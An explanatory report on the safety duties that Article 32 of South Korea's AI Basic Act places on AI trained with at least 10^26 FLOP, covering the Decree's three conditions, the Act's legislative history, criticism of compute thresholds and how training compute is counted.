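# Safety duties above a training-compute threshold in South Korea's AI Basic Act

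## The AI Basic Act and its layers of rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides public support for the country's AI industry and imposes duties on companies that offer AI in Korea, including foreign ones. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) writes the detailed rules and enforces them. The law's full title is the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, and many English texts call it the "AI Framework Act". Both short names translate the Korean word *gibonbeop*, which literally means "basic act". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "framework act" because a Korean guide to legal translation recommends it.

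Article 32 of the Act covers the most powerful AI, meaning AI that took at least 10^26 floating-point operations to train and meets two further conditions. A government decree sets the compute threshold and the two other conditions.

### Training compute and the stages of a model's life

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The Korean threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

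The threshold is a cumulative total of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The law firm summary Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes it correctly, but some accounts of the Korean decree put it at 10^26 operations "per second". Floating-point operations per second, often abbreviated "FLOPS", measure a computer's speed, so a threshold in those units would regulate hardware, and no computer comes near 10^26 FLOPS. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 FLOP per second takes 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster ten times as fast takes under twelve days. The threshold treats both runs alike because they use the same training compute.

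Legislators use total training compute as a rough stand-in for how capable a model is likely to be. A developer can work it out before there is a finished model to test.

A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next outputs closer to the desired ones. For a language model, the longest phase usually consists of predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a working model, typically on much less data, to make it follow instructions or specialise in medical questions, for example. The original developer can do this, and so can another company with access to the model.

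A developer can use a working model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, and may do so well before anyone outside has access. Release comes when outsiders get access through an app, a paid connection to the developer's servers, or published weights that anyone can download. Training, internal use and release can overlap, since a developer may use an early version internally while training continues and may keep fine-tuning after release. A law can therefore use training compute to decide which models it covers and still impose no duty until release.

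A model is also narrower than an AI system, which is the finished application that people use. *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), by the software industry association BSA, gives the example of one language model used in hundreds of systems, including translation apps and chatbots. Training compute is a property of the model, but Article 32 refers to an "AI system", and BSA wants MSIT to specify which of the two the duty applies to.

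### Three regulatory tracks

The lawyer Andrew Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the Act as having "three distinct regulatory tracks".

*Transparency (Article 31).* A company must tell users in advance if a product or service runs on generative AI (AI that produces text, sound, images or video) or on high-impact AI, which is covered below. It must also label generative AI output as such. If sound, images or video could pass for real, it must make clear to users that AI generated them, with some leeway for works of art. This track affects far more companies than the others. By late September 2026, MSIT's help desk for the Act had taken 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, as the journalist 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

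Article 32 sets safety duties above the training-compute threshold. A company whose AI falls under the article must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the AI's entire life cycle. It must also run a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and submit the results of these measures to the Minister of Science and ICT.

*High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35).* This category covers AI that is used in fields the Act lists, such as energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, criminal investigation, hiring, lending, transport and schooling, and that could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. A company must check beforehand whether its AI qualifies, and it can ask MSIT to confirm. If it does, the company needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records. It must also "endeavor"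 to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights, which is a softer obligation than the others.

MSIT interprets the high-impact category narrowly. Its guidelines limit the hiring entry to fully automated hiring, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* by Sangchul Park (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University. The ministry has remarked that few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver under set conditions.

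Each track has its own trigger, so one product can fall under several. Suppose a developer trains a language model past 10^26 FLOP, the model also meets the other two conditions, and the developer sells it both as a chatbot and as a service that hires staff with no human involved. Article 31 applies to both services, Article 32 applies because of the model, and Articles 33 to 35 apply only to the hiring service. The developer would then have to submit its safety results to MSIT under Article 32 and keep a separate risk management plan under Article 34. A small model that makes lending decisions may be high-impact AI even if it is far below Article 32's compute threshold. The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advises companies to keep these two sets of safety duties separate for the same reason.

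Article 36 adds a rule outside the three tracks: foreign companies above certain sizes, with no office in Korea, must appoint a representative there.

### Why the Act took this form

The AI Basic Act subsidises AI, requires labels on deepfakes and regulates frontier models, which is an odd combination for a single law. Park, who closely observed much of its making, attributes the combination to the ministry's haste and to the groups whose consent the ministry needed.

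The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019. MSIT led the work through the branch that had once been the Ministry of Information and Communication, the telecoms regulator. That branch had spent years extending its authority from post and telephones to internet providers and then to digital platforms. Park argues that it chose a law covering every industry at once, on the European model, partly to secure authority over AI for itself against rival agencies. It also wanted the law passed quickly, so it combined promotion and regulation in one bill to give every camp a reason to vote for it.

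Civic groups were the hardest to win over. The lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy led the campaign for a law like the EU's, with outright bans on some uses of AI. MSIT's early bill contained the principle of "allow first, regulate later", which became the main point of dispute. Civic groups attacked it in March 2023, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it that August, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The next National Assembly dropped the principle but did not adopt the bans. Ministry officials have hinted to Park that the duties in the Act were a political concession made in exchange for its support for industry.

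Industry pushed for lighter duties, though not very hard. Naver, which leads Google in Korean web search, and Kakao, which dominates messaging, liked the Act's support for industry but worried about its duties. Park thinks their existence mattered more than their lobbying, because having large domestic platforms gave Korea, unlike most open economies, a reason to regulate more lightly than the EU. American companies lobbied through BSA, which asked for clearer definitions as early as 2021. The Korean government listened, with its alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes in mind.

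Article 32 has different origins from the rest of the Act. Park connects it with the declarations that governments signed at the 2023 Bletchley and 2024 Seoul AI summits, and with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed.

A parliamentary committee merged 19 bills into one in November 2024 (the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* counts 20). On 17 December the chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee urged members to pass the text and fix any unfinished parts later by amendment. The Assembly passed it nine days later.

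Park's sequence of events rests on minutes, press releases and published statements. The account of motives is more open to dispute, because Park advised MSIT against the European model in 2021, has campaigned for amendments since, and relies on personal observation for what officials privately wanted. Park concedes that the ministry hurried not only out of ambition but also because the Korean public tends to blame the government when an accident happens and no law was in place.

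Before the Act passed, MSIT presented it as a balance between promotion and regulation. Afterwards the ministry called it "pro-innovation", and on the day the Act took effect, the ministry declared a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". In keeping with that principle, it has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year.

### Act, Decree, Notice and guidelines

The Assembly left much of the detail to the executive, so a company cannot learn its duties from the Act alone. The law firm Baker Botts' note *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers of rules, and Article 32 uses all four.

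1. The Act, which the National Assembly passed, creates the duty. It leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree and the methods of compliance to the minister.
2. The Enforcement Decree (the Decree), which the President issues, supplies the figure of 10^26 FLOP and the two further conditions.
3. A Notice, which the minister issues under Article 32(3), fixes how companies must carry out the duty and how they submit results.
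4. Guidelines from MSIT add methods, worked examples and forms.

The Act, the Decree and any final Notice that MSIT issues under Article 32 are binding on companies. MSIT intends the guidelines to shape practice, but they are not binding. A company that departs from them must still satisfy Article 32 in some other way.

MSIT has written two drafts of the Article 32 Notice. The 2025 draft Notice came out in September 2025 in a package with an early draft of the Decree and draft guidelines. Baker Botts dates the package to 8 September, and Park dates it to 17 September. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported that MSIT then opened a formal 40-day consultation on the Decree. The Decree and the guidelines were ready when the Act took effect, but the Notice was not. In its August 2026 comments on the 2026 draft Notice, BSA still described Article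 32 as resting on the Act, the Decree and non-binding guidelines.

The Assembly had already amended the Act. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's bulletin *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), some of the changes applied from 22 January 2026, and MSIT planned to bring in the rest, together with an amended Decree, on 21 July. The changes concern public purchasing of AI, help with costs, start-up funding and research institutes, and do not affect the safety threshold.

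| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | The National Assembly passes the Act | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates (officially publishes) the Act | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 8 September 2025 | MSIT releases a draft Decree, the 2025 draft Notice and draft guidelines | Baker Botts |
| 12 November to 22 December 2025 | MSIT consults on the formal draft Decree | Asia Business Daily |
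| 20 January 2026 | The government promulgates the amendments to the Act | Shin & Kim |
| 21 January 2026 | The government issues the Decree | Park |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act and the Decree take effect; MSIT publishes the guidelines | International Trade Administration; Park |
| 21 July 2026 | Planned start of the amended Decree and the remaining amendments | Shin & Kim |
| 24 August 2026 | BSA comments on the 2026 draft Notice, then under consultation | BSA |

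MSIT does not appear to have announced a final version of the 2026 draft Notice, so as of early December 2026 it is safer to assume that it remains a draft. BSA had asked for a delay in finalising it, arguing that a working group MSIT set up in March 2026 was still reviewing the Act, including Article 32.

On that assumption, the Act already requires a company with AI above the threshold to manage risks and submit results to the minister, but the deadlines and definitions in the 2026 draft Notice have no legal force yet. The only detailed instructions the company can consult are non-binding guidelines.

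## The three conditions that bring AI under the safety duty

Article 32(1) of the Act applies to any "AI system in which the cumulative amount of computation for learning" reaches a standard set by presidential decree. A company with such a system must manage the system's risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle" and have arrangements for dealing with safety accidents. Compute is the only criterion in Article 32 itself.

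Article 24(1) of the Decree supplies the standard, and compute is only one part of it. The AI must meet three conditions:

1. *Compute.* Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
2. *Technology.* The company "constructed and operated" it with the "most advanced AI technology".
3. *Risk.* It could have a "widespread and significant impact" on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

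The quoted phrases in the list are BSA's English renderings of the Korean text.

All three conditions must hold. The law firm bulletin Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) joins them with "and", and BSA refers to AI that meets all of them. Some summaries are less strict, including BSA's own. A page after listing the conditions, it treats any AI trained above 10^26 FLOP as within scope, which would make the other two conditions pointless.

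The technology and risk conditions can only exempt AI that meets the compute threshold. For example, the developer of a weather-forecasting system trained with 2 x 10^26 FLOP and the newest methods could reasonably conclude that it poses no widespread risk to life or rights, in which case Article 32 would not apply. Article 32 would also not apply to a chatbot that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen if its training took 9 x 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold.

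Shin & Kim call AI that meets the conditions both "large-scale AI" and "high-performance AI". Neither term means high-impact AI, which is a separate category in Articles 33 to 35.

### What each condition adds

The compute condition matters most, and it is the only one of the three with a number in it. It applies to every kind of AI system, whereas California's law covers only general-purpose models. The Act defines an AI system, in CSET's translation, as one that "infers results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions" with some degree of autonomy and adaptability. The technology policy think tank ITIF objects in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that this definition is broad enough to include statistical models in a spreadsheet. The breadth has little effect on small systems under Article 32, since no spreadsheet model uses anywhere near 10^26 FLOP. It matters more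 for very large systems, because a model for driving cars or designing proteins can be covered even if it cannot hold a conversation.

The Act's one general exception is for AI that serves only national defence or national security, whatever its training compute. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release that accompanied the formal draft of the Decree, notes that the EU has a similar exclusion.

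The technology condition depends on what counts as the most advanced technology, which changes from year to year, so a model can meet the condition at launch and perhaps fail it later while people still use it. The word "operated" supports this reading because it refers to how the company runs the AI as well as how the company built it. A company could then argue in 2029 that its 2026 model is no longer state of the art and that the duty has lapsed. The condition could also be read more strictly, so that a system that was at the frontier when the company built it remains covered. The phrases that BSA quotes do not settle which reading is correct.

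It is also unclear how close to the frontier a model must be. A developer six months behind the leader may use nearly the same methods and still deny that they are the most advanced. The Act's definition of "AI technology" makes that denial harder to defend because it covers hardware and software as well as applications. A company that trains an old design on the newest chips might therefore meet the condition through its hardware alone.

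The risk condition resembles the definition of high-impact AI, which also refers to life, safety and fundamental rights. High-impact AI must operate in a field that the Act lists, such as hiring or health care, but the risk condition applies in any field, so a general chatbot can meet it. The risk condition also requires the effect to be widespread as well as significant. Software that could gravely harm a few people, such as a program for one rare medical procedure, might therefore be high-impact AI without meeting the risk condition.

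"Fundamental rights" is a broad term in Korea. BSA, in its objections to the incident-reporting rules, notes that the constitution's list includes equality, privacy, freedom of occupation and the right of property. A chatbot with tens of millions of users affects several of these, so a condition based on rights alone would exclude very few models above 10^26 FLOP. Whether a model is excluded therefore depends mainly on the qualifiers "widespread and significant", which the Decree does not quantify.

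To find out whether its AI poses a widespread and significant risk, a company has to assess the AI's risks, which is also the first thing Article 32 requires of companies under the duty. A company that takes the question seriously will have done part of the work before it knows whether the law applies, while a less careful one can quickly decide that the risk is small. It is also unclear whether the company should judge the risk before or after it adds safeguards. If safeguards count, a developer could train a model that would be dangerous without them, add filters that block the worst requests, and conclude that the law meant to require those filters does not apply.

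### Who judges technology and risk

The company first judges for itself whether its AI meets the three conditions. For high-impact AI, the Act lets a company ask MSIT whether its AI qualifies, and the ministry normally has 30 days to answer, with one extension of 30 days. Article 32 has no equivalent procedure. A company in doubt can ask MSIT's help desk for guidance on how the Act and the Decree apply.

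MSIT may never learn that a company has decided its AI is not covered. Article 32(2) requires companies to submit the results of their safety measures, but only if their AI falls under the duty. A developer that trains a model past 10^26 FLOP and decides that the risk condition does not hold has nothing to submit, and Article 32 does not require it to explain its reasoning. MSIT can later challenge the decision under its general power to demand data, investigate and order corrections. If the company still disagreed, the dispute would go to court, as Baker Botts expects for disputes over high-impact AI.

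The minister has limited means of making the "most advanced" and "widespread and significant" conditions more precise. Article 32(3), the basis for the Notice, does not mention which AI the duty covers, and MSIT can publish examples only in its non-binding safety guidelines. In its comments on the 2026 draft Notice, BSA complains at some length that "substantial modification" and "substantial contribution", which both affect the compute condition, are undefined. It does not complain about the other two conditions. Its members may accept their vagueness because these conditions can only exempt a company from the duty.

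### From the September 2025 drafts to the final Decree

MSIT released the first draft Decree on 8 September 2025 and the first draft Notices and guidelines on 17 September, so commentators give two dates for one package. The draft Decree contained the 10^26 FLOP figure, and the 2025 draft Notice contained the further criteria.

It was unclear at the time how those criteria related to compute. Baker Botts described the 2025 draft Notice as using "both a compute-based threshold" and extra risk-based criteria, which suggests that an AI had to meet both. But the same note later describes a gateway for systems trained above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". The first reading narrows the duty, while the second would have let the ministry apply the duty to a dangerous model of any size.

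The formal draft of the Decree, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) opened for comment on 12 November 2025, indicated that AI would probably have to meet all three conditions. MSIT explained that even AI above the threshold would face further criteria, based on how advanced the technology was and on the level of risk. The provision was Article 23 in the draft but is Article 24 in the final Decree, where Article 23 covers transparency, so article numbers in 2025 commentary may not match the final text.

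The final Decree states the technology and risk conditions itself, next to the compute condition. The Article 32 Notice was not ready when the Act took effect, so if part of the definition of covered AI had depended on it, companies would have begun 2026 without a complete written definition. Moving the conditions into the Decree also restricts the minister, who can amend a Notice but needs the President to amend the Decree.

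These changes gave no one a new duty, and some critics already thought the rules too weak. On the day the November draft came out, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025) reported complaints from civil society that the regulation was "virtually non-existent". Many critics also called the definition of "high-risk AI" under safety management obligations excessively narrow. They may have meant either high-impact AI or the AI covered by Article 32, since the phrase fits both. Industry groups, meanwhile, complained that regulation would hold back Korean AI.

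### Where the figure of 10^26 comes from

MSIT said in its November press release that it set the threshold in light of advances in AI technology and the direction of regulation abroad, and it gave the American standard of 10^26 FLOP as an example. An annex lists California's threshold of 10^26 alongside the EU's 10^25. The release gives no technical reason why risk would become serious at 10^26 FLOP in particular.

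The American figure comes from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Department of Commerce to set technical criteria for which models developers had to report to the government. Until the department did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was therefore provisional, and it triggered reporting, a lighter burden than the risk management that Article 32 requires. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because of the danger of engineered pathogens. Korea did not adopt this lower threshold, so a biological model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls far outside Article 32, though it would have been reportable under the Biden order.

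President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, one day before the Korean government promulgated the AI Basic Act. By then, American state bills were also using the 10^26 figure. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that influenced Article 32, combined it with a minimum training cost of $100 million. California's later frontier AI law kept the compute figure, but it was still a bill when MSIT first proposed 10^26 in its first draft Decree. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, three weeks after MSIT published the draft, and by November the ministry was citing it as an enacted US statute.

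MSIT could have followed the EU, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Korea's threshold. A chip that sustains 4 x 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in a large training run, takes about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that costs nearly $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the same terms costs about $14 million, which many more companies can afford, including Korean ones.

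In early 2026 no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP, and outside estimates put only a few American models above it. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the Korean duty would have covered more foreign models and come much closer to applying to domestic developers. MSIT did not give this as its reason for choosing the higher threshold, but it fits the ministry's stated aim of keeping regulation to the minimum necessary. The Korean rule is also lighter than the difference in thresholds suggests, because a model above the EU's threshold is presumed to be covered unless its developer rebuts the presumption, whereas a model above Korea's must still meet two more conditions before any duty arises.

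### Compute as a measure of risk

The case for using training compute as a proxy for ability is that more compute has produced more capable models for most of the past decade. A developer also plans its compute budget before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold and prepare for it. Tests of the finished model come later, and their results depend on which tests the developer chooses and how hard it tries to bring out dangerous abilities. A compute figure is much harder to dispute, though the counting methods leave some room for argument.

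Because compute is expensive, the threshold also roughly separates large companies from small ones. A firm that can spend over $100 million on a training run can afford a safety team. Universities and start-ups that train small models never have to consult Article 32, whereas a rule based on risk alone would require them all to check whether it applied.

ITIF thinks the defects outweigh these advantages and wants the Assembly to delete compute from Article 32. It mainly objects that compute measures the resources that go into a model, not what happens when people use it. Citing researchers at Stanford University, it adds that compute does not reliably predict a model's abilities or risks. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute. A threshold that covers large language models may miss powerful vision models, and a lower one would cover many harmless systems.

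The last of these points is persuasive in the case of the Korean rule, which applies one figure to every kind of AI. The first is less persuasive, because a threshold doesn't have to measure risk precisely if it is only used to decide who must then assess the risk, as in Article 32. The serious concern is that dangerous models may stay below the threshold, and several developments make that more likely.

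ITIF cites faster chips and more efficient algorithms as reasons why a fixed threshold soon goes out of date, but the two have opposite effects. Faster chips make 10^26 FLOP cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, including some whose models are ordinary by then. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so strong models can fall below it. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP in 2026 could be matched in 2029 by one that needs 1.25 x 10^25. The later model would be below Korea's threshold but above the EU's, though about four months later an equally capable model could be below the EU's too.

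Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, also gives the small model part of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on the written reasoning of its large model R1. Unless the rules count some of the large model's compute toward the small one's total, a distilled model will usually fall far below 10^26 FLOP.

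According to ITIF, fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's impact with little extra compute. South Korea counts fine-tuning compute towards the threshold, but this brings in only models that were already close to it. If a company fine-tunes a model trained with 5 x 10^25 FLOP using one per cent more compute, the total rises to 5.05 x 10^25 FLOP and the model stays outside the duty, however much its behaviour has changed.

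The compute condition also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. This gap has grown with reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The operator of such a model can often get better results by letting it work longer, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer, but this compute doesn't count because it isn't used for training. If two companies ran the same model, one for quick replies and the other as a thousand cooperating agents, the compute counted under the condition would be the same for both.

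ITIF proposes instead that the AI Safety Research Institute, which the Act already provides for, evaluate models after deployment. The institute would test models in use in sectors such as health care and finance, track failures and incidents, and publish its findings. This would catch problems that laboratory tests miss, because a model may behave differently in a hospital than in the lab. It would also cover small models that turn out to be harmful.

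The institute's testing would start after the public had been exposed to a system. If the developer had published the model's weights, it would then be too late to withdraw the model, since anyone may have kept a copy. The institute would also need some way to choose which of thousands of systems to test, and compute is one of the easiest ways to make a first selection. The Assembly could adopt the proposal and keep the threshold, so that the institute tested deployed systems while Article 32 still required the largest developers to look for risks themselves. ITIF treats the two as alternatives partly because it regards the duties in Articles 31 to 36 as burdensome in general.

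The technology and risk conditions address the objection only for harmless models above the compute threshold. Once 10^26 FLOP becomes routine, the technology condition should exclude models that are no longer at the frontier, and the risk condition can exclude a large but harmless scientific model at any time. Neither condition helps with models that are efficient, distilled or gain their capability in use, because both matter only for AI that reaches 10^26 FLOP. Compute fails as a measure of danger in these cases, and the Decree has no remedy for them.

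The two extra conditions reduce the predictability that made a compute threshold attractive. A developer planning a run of 3 x 10^26 FLOP knows it will meet the compute condition, but it cannot be sure of being covered until someone has judged the technology and the risk. The company makes that judgment first, and it has an interest in the answer. This may matter little for the handful of developers now above 10^26 FLOP, since a leading laboratory would find it awkward to tell MSIT that its newest model was neither advanced nor risky. It will matter more as compute gets cheaper and companies that can plausibly make that claim cross the threshold.

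To address the gap, a rule would need an alternative to the compute threshold, so that MSIT could designate a model below it on evidence of the model's abilities, as the European Commission can in the EU. The designation route that Baker Botts described in September 2025 would have been one way to do this. BSA expects the working group reviewing the Act to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

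## How training compute is counted and which models pass 10^26

Neither the Act nor the Decree specifies which computation counts toward the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Article 32 refers only to the cumulative computation used for "learning". For any large training run, a developer also uses computation to filter data, test designs, restart after crashes and generate training data with other models, and it isn't obvious how much of this belongs in the total. MSIT's fullest answer is in the 2026 draft Notice, which has no legal force yet.

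### What the 2026 draft Notice includes

In BSA's English translation, Article 3(2) of the 2026 draft Notice counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Another clause lets a company exclude computation that made "no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities". BSA's quotation omits some words from the middle of that clause, so the full text may contain examples or conditions that narrow the exclusion.

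Data pre-processing adds little compute. It prepares the training text by removing duplicates and spam, and often by running a small model over every page to score its quality. A model needs about two operations per parameter (or weight) to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. A filter with a billion parameters can therefore score 100 trillion tokens using about 2 x 10^23 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the threshold. Fine-tuning can add far more compute.

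The Korean version of the same filing, BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), describes the exclusion more clearly. It uses *seongneung*, which usually means "performance", where the English version has "capabilities". The clause also allows a company to leave the computation out but does not require it to.

Under this wording, the test is whether performance actually improved. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, does not improve performance on most measures and sometimes slightly worsens it, so a company could argue that this training does not count. Excluding it would be sensible, because developers near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to do less of it.

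"Substantial" is harder to apply. A developer may fine-tune a model in a hundred small rounds, none of which improves it much, though the last version is far better than the first. The developer can leave out every round if it judges them separately, but must count them all if it judges them together. BSA objects to the lack of a definition because companies routinely fine-tune and adapt models and need to know when this could bring them under Article 32. The risk is narrower than BSA suggests, because the exclusion can never raise a total and can only hurt a company that leaves out computation and later finds that MSIT disagrees.

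MSIT may also have put the counting rule in the wrong instrument. The rule helps determine which companies have the duty, but Article 32(3) covers only how they carry it out. A company slightly above 10^26 FLOP could therefore argue in court that Article 3(2) exceeds the minister's powers. MSIT could remove that argument by moving the rule into the Decree.

The EU and California count much the same things, with different exceptions. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, for example, a provider counts the computation it uses to generate synthetic training data, but not the computation behind publicly accessible data. The guidelines also allow an error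 of up to 30 per cent in the estimate. California's statute counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not mention data preparation or synthetic data, and it has no exclusion for computation that achieved nothing. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training in an integer format. The main difference is that the EU recital defines what counts by the purpose of the computation, while the Korean exclusion depends on the result.

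### Hard cases

When chips break down during training, the developer restarts the run from its last saved copy and loses the work done since. That loss is usually modest. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, but its cluster still did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time. The lost work contributed nothing to the finished model, so a company could leave it out of its compute count.

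Whether an abandoned run counts can make a bigger difference. Suppose a developer uses 4 x 10^25 FLOP on a run that goes wrong, then starts again from scratch and completes a second run with 8 x 10^25. The total is 1.2 x 10^26 if the first run counts, but below the threshold if it doesn't. Nothing from the first run is in the finished model, but the developer probably learned from it which settings to avoid, and a strict official could call that a contribution. If the developer had instead continued from a saved copy of the failed run, the steps up to that copy would clearly count because they would be part of the finished model.

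It is also unclear whether the trial runs that developers use to choose a design count towards the threshold. Together, these runs can use a lot of computing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. If experiments counted, more models would pass 10^26, and developers would have to decide which model a general experiment belonged to. MSIT probably meant the exclusion to keep this kind of computing out, but the phrase "training-related" is broad enough to include it.

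Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training since about 2024. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, many times. A program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Both producing the attempts and learning from them take computation. Producing an attempt is the same process as answering a user, so a company might say that this part isn't training.

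Whether a developer counts the compute used to produce attempts in reinforcement learning can decide whether a model meets the compute condition. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token (explained below), this takes 3 x 10^25 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces 100 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 2 x 10^25 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Learning from all of them takes another 6 x 10^25. The total is 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold, if the developer counts producing the attempts, and 9 x 10^25, below it, if it doesn't. The draft's wording favours counting it, since the model would have nothing to learn from without the attempts. A developer also couldn't easily leave out the failed attempts, because the algorithm learns from those too.

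Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a model, raises a similar issue. The phrases that BSA quotes do not mention it, but generating training text is at least as closely related to training as cleaning it is. This often takes little computation. A model with 200 billion parameters can generate 10 trillion tokens with 4 x 10^24 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the threshold. The main difficulty is that a company that buys or downloads text generated by someone else's model usually can't tell how much computation was used. The EU's exception for publicly accessible data solves part of this problem, and MSIT could adopt it.

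In distillation, a large "teacher" model's outputs are synthetic data for a small "student", so the developer can count them as such. It is less clear whether the student's total should also include the computation that trained the teacher. On a narrow reading it should not, because that computation trained a different model. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a 3 x 10^26 FLOP teacher would then be at one per cent of the threshold. On a wide reading, the student's total would be just over 3 x 10^26 FLOP, as would the total for every other model distilled from the same teacher, including one small enough to run on a phone.

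The wide reading would close the biggest gap in the compute condition, but nearly all of these small models would then need individual exemptions under the technology and risk conditions. Developers who had used another company's model as a teacher could not work out their totals, because the leading companies rarely publish training compute. MSIT more likely intends the narrow reading, which leaves the gap open.

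Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a technical supplement to an essay in favour of limits on the most powerful AI, proposes a much wider way of counting. For a given model output, it counts the computations whose results, if different, could have changed that output. This would include the teacher's training and the generation of synthetic data, whoever did it, but not an abandoned run whose results the developer threw away. The definition is principled and hard to evade, but a company would need records from every earlier developer in the chain to apply it.

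Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Suppose a base model took 6 x 10^25 FLOP to train, and a company merges two fine-tuned versions of it, each of which took another 10^24 FLOP. Adding the two versions' totals gives 1.22 x 10^26, but this counts the base model twice. Counting every operation once gives 6.2 x 10^25, which is the better answer. If the two models came from separate training runs of 6 x 10^25 each, a total of 1.2 x 10^26 would be fair, even though neither run reached the threshold by itself.

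A chatbot may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another. Because Article 32 refers to an "AI system", a company whose chatbot uses two models, each trained separately with 6 x 10^25 FLOP, might have to add their training compute together. The total would then pass 10^26, although using the models together makes neither one more capable. BSA's request that MSIT apply the duty to models would also settle this, since each model's compute would be counted separately.

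### Three methods of measurement

MSIT's safety guidelines cover how to count training compute. Baker Botts found three approaches in the September 2025 draft: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, notes that the draft also covered when a company should assess its total and which components to include. The final guidelines also help companies determine whether Article 32 applies to them, and MSIT may revise the guidelines as technology changes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*.

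A theoretical estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of training text. For each token, the model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

training compute = 6 x parameters x training tokens

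Llama 3.1 405B has 4.05 x 10^11 parameters, and Meta trained it on about 1.56 x 10^13 tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. That is 3.8 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 38 per cent of Korea's threshold of 10^26. To reach Korea's threshold, Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

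Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so a developer applying the formula should count only the active ones. Pre-processing, synthetic data and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning need separate estimates. A developer can use the formula before training starts, and outsiders can check the result if they know its two inputs.

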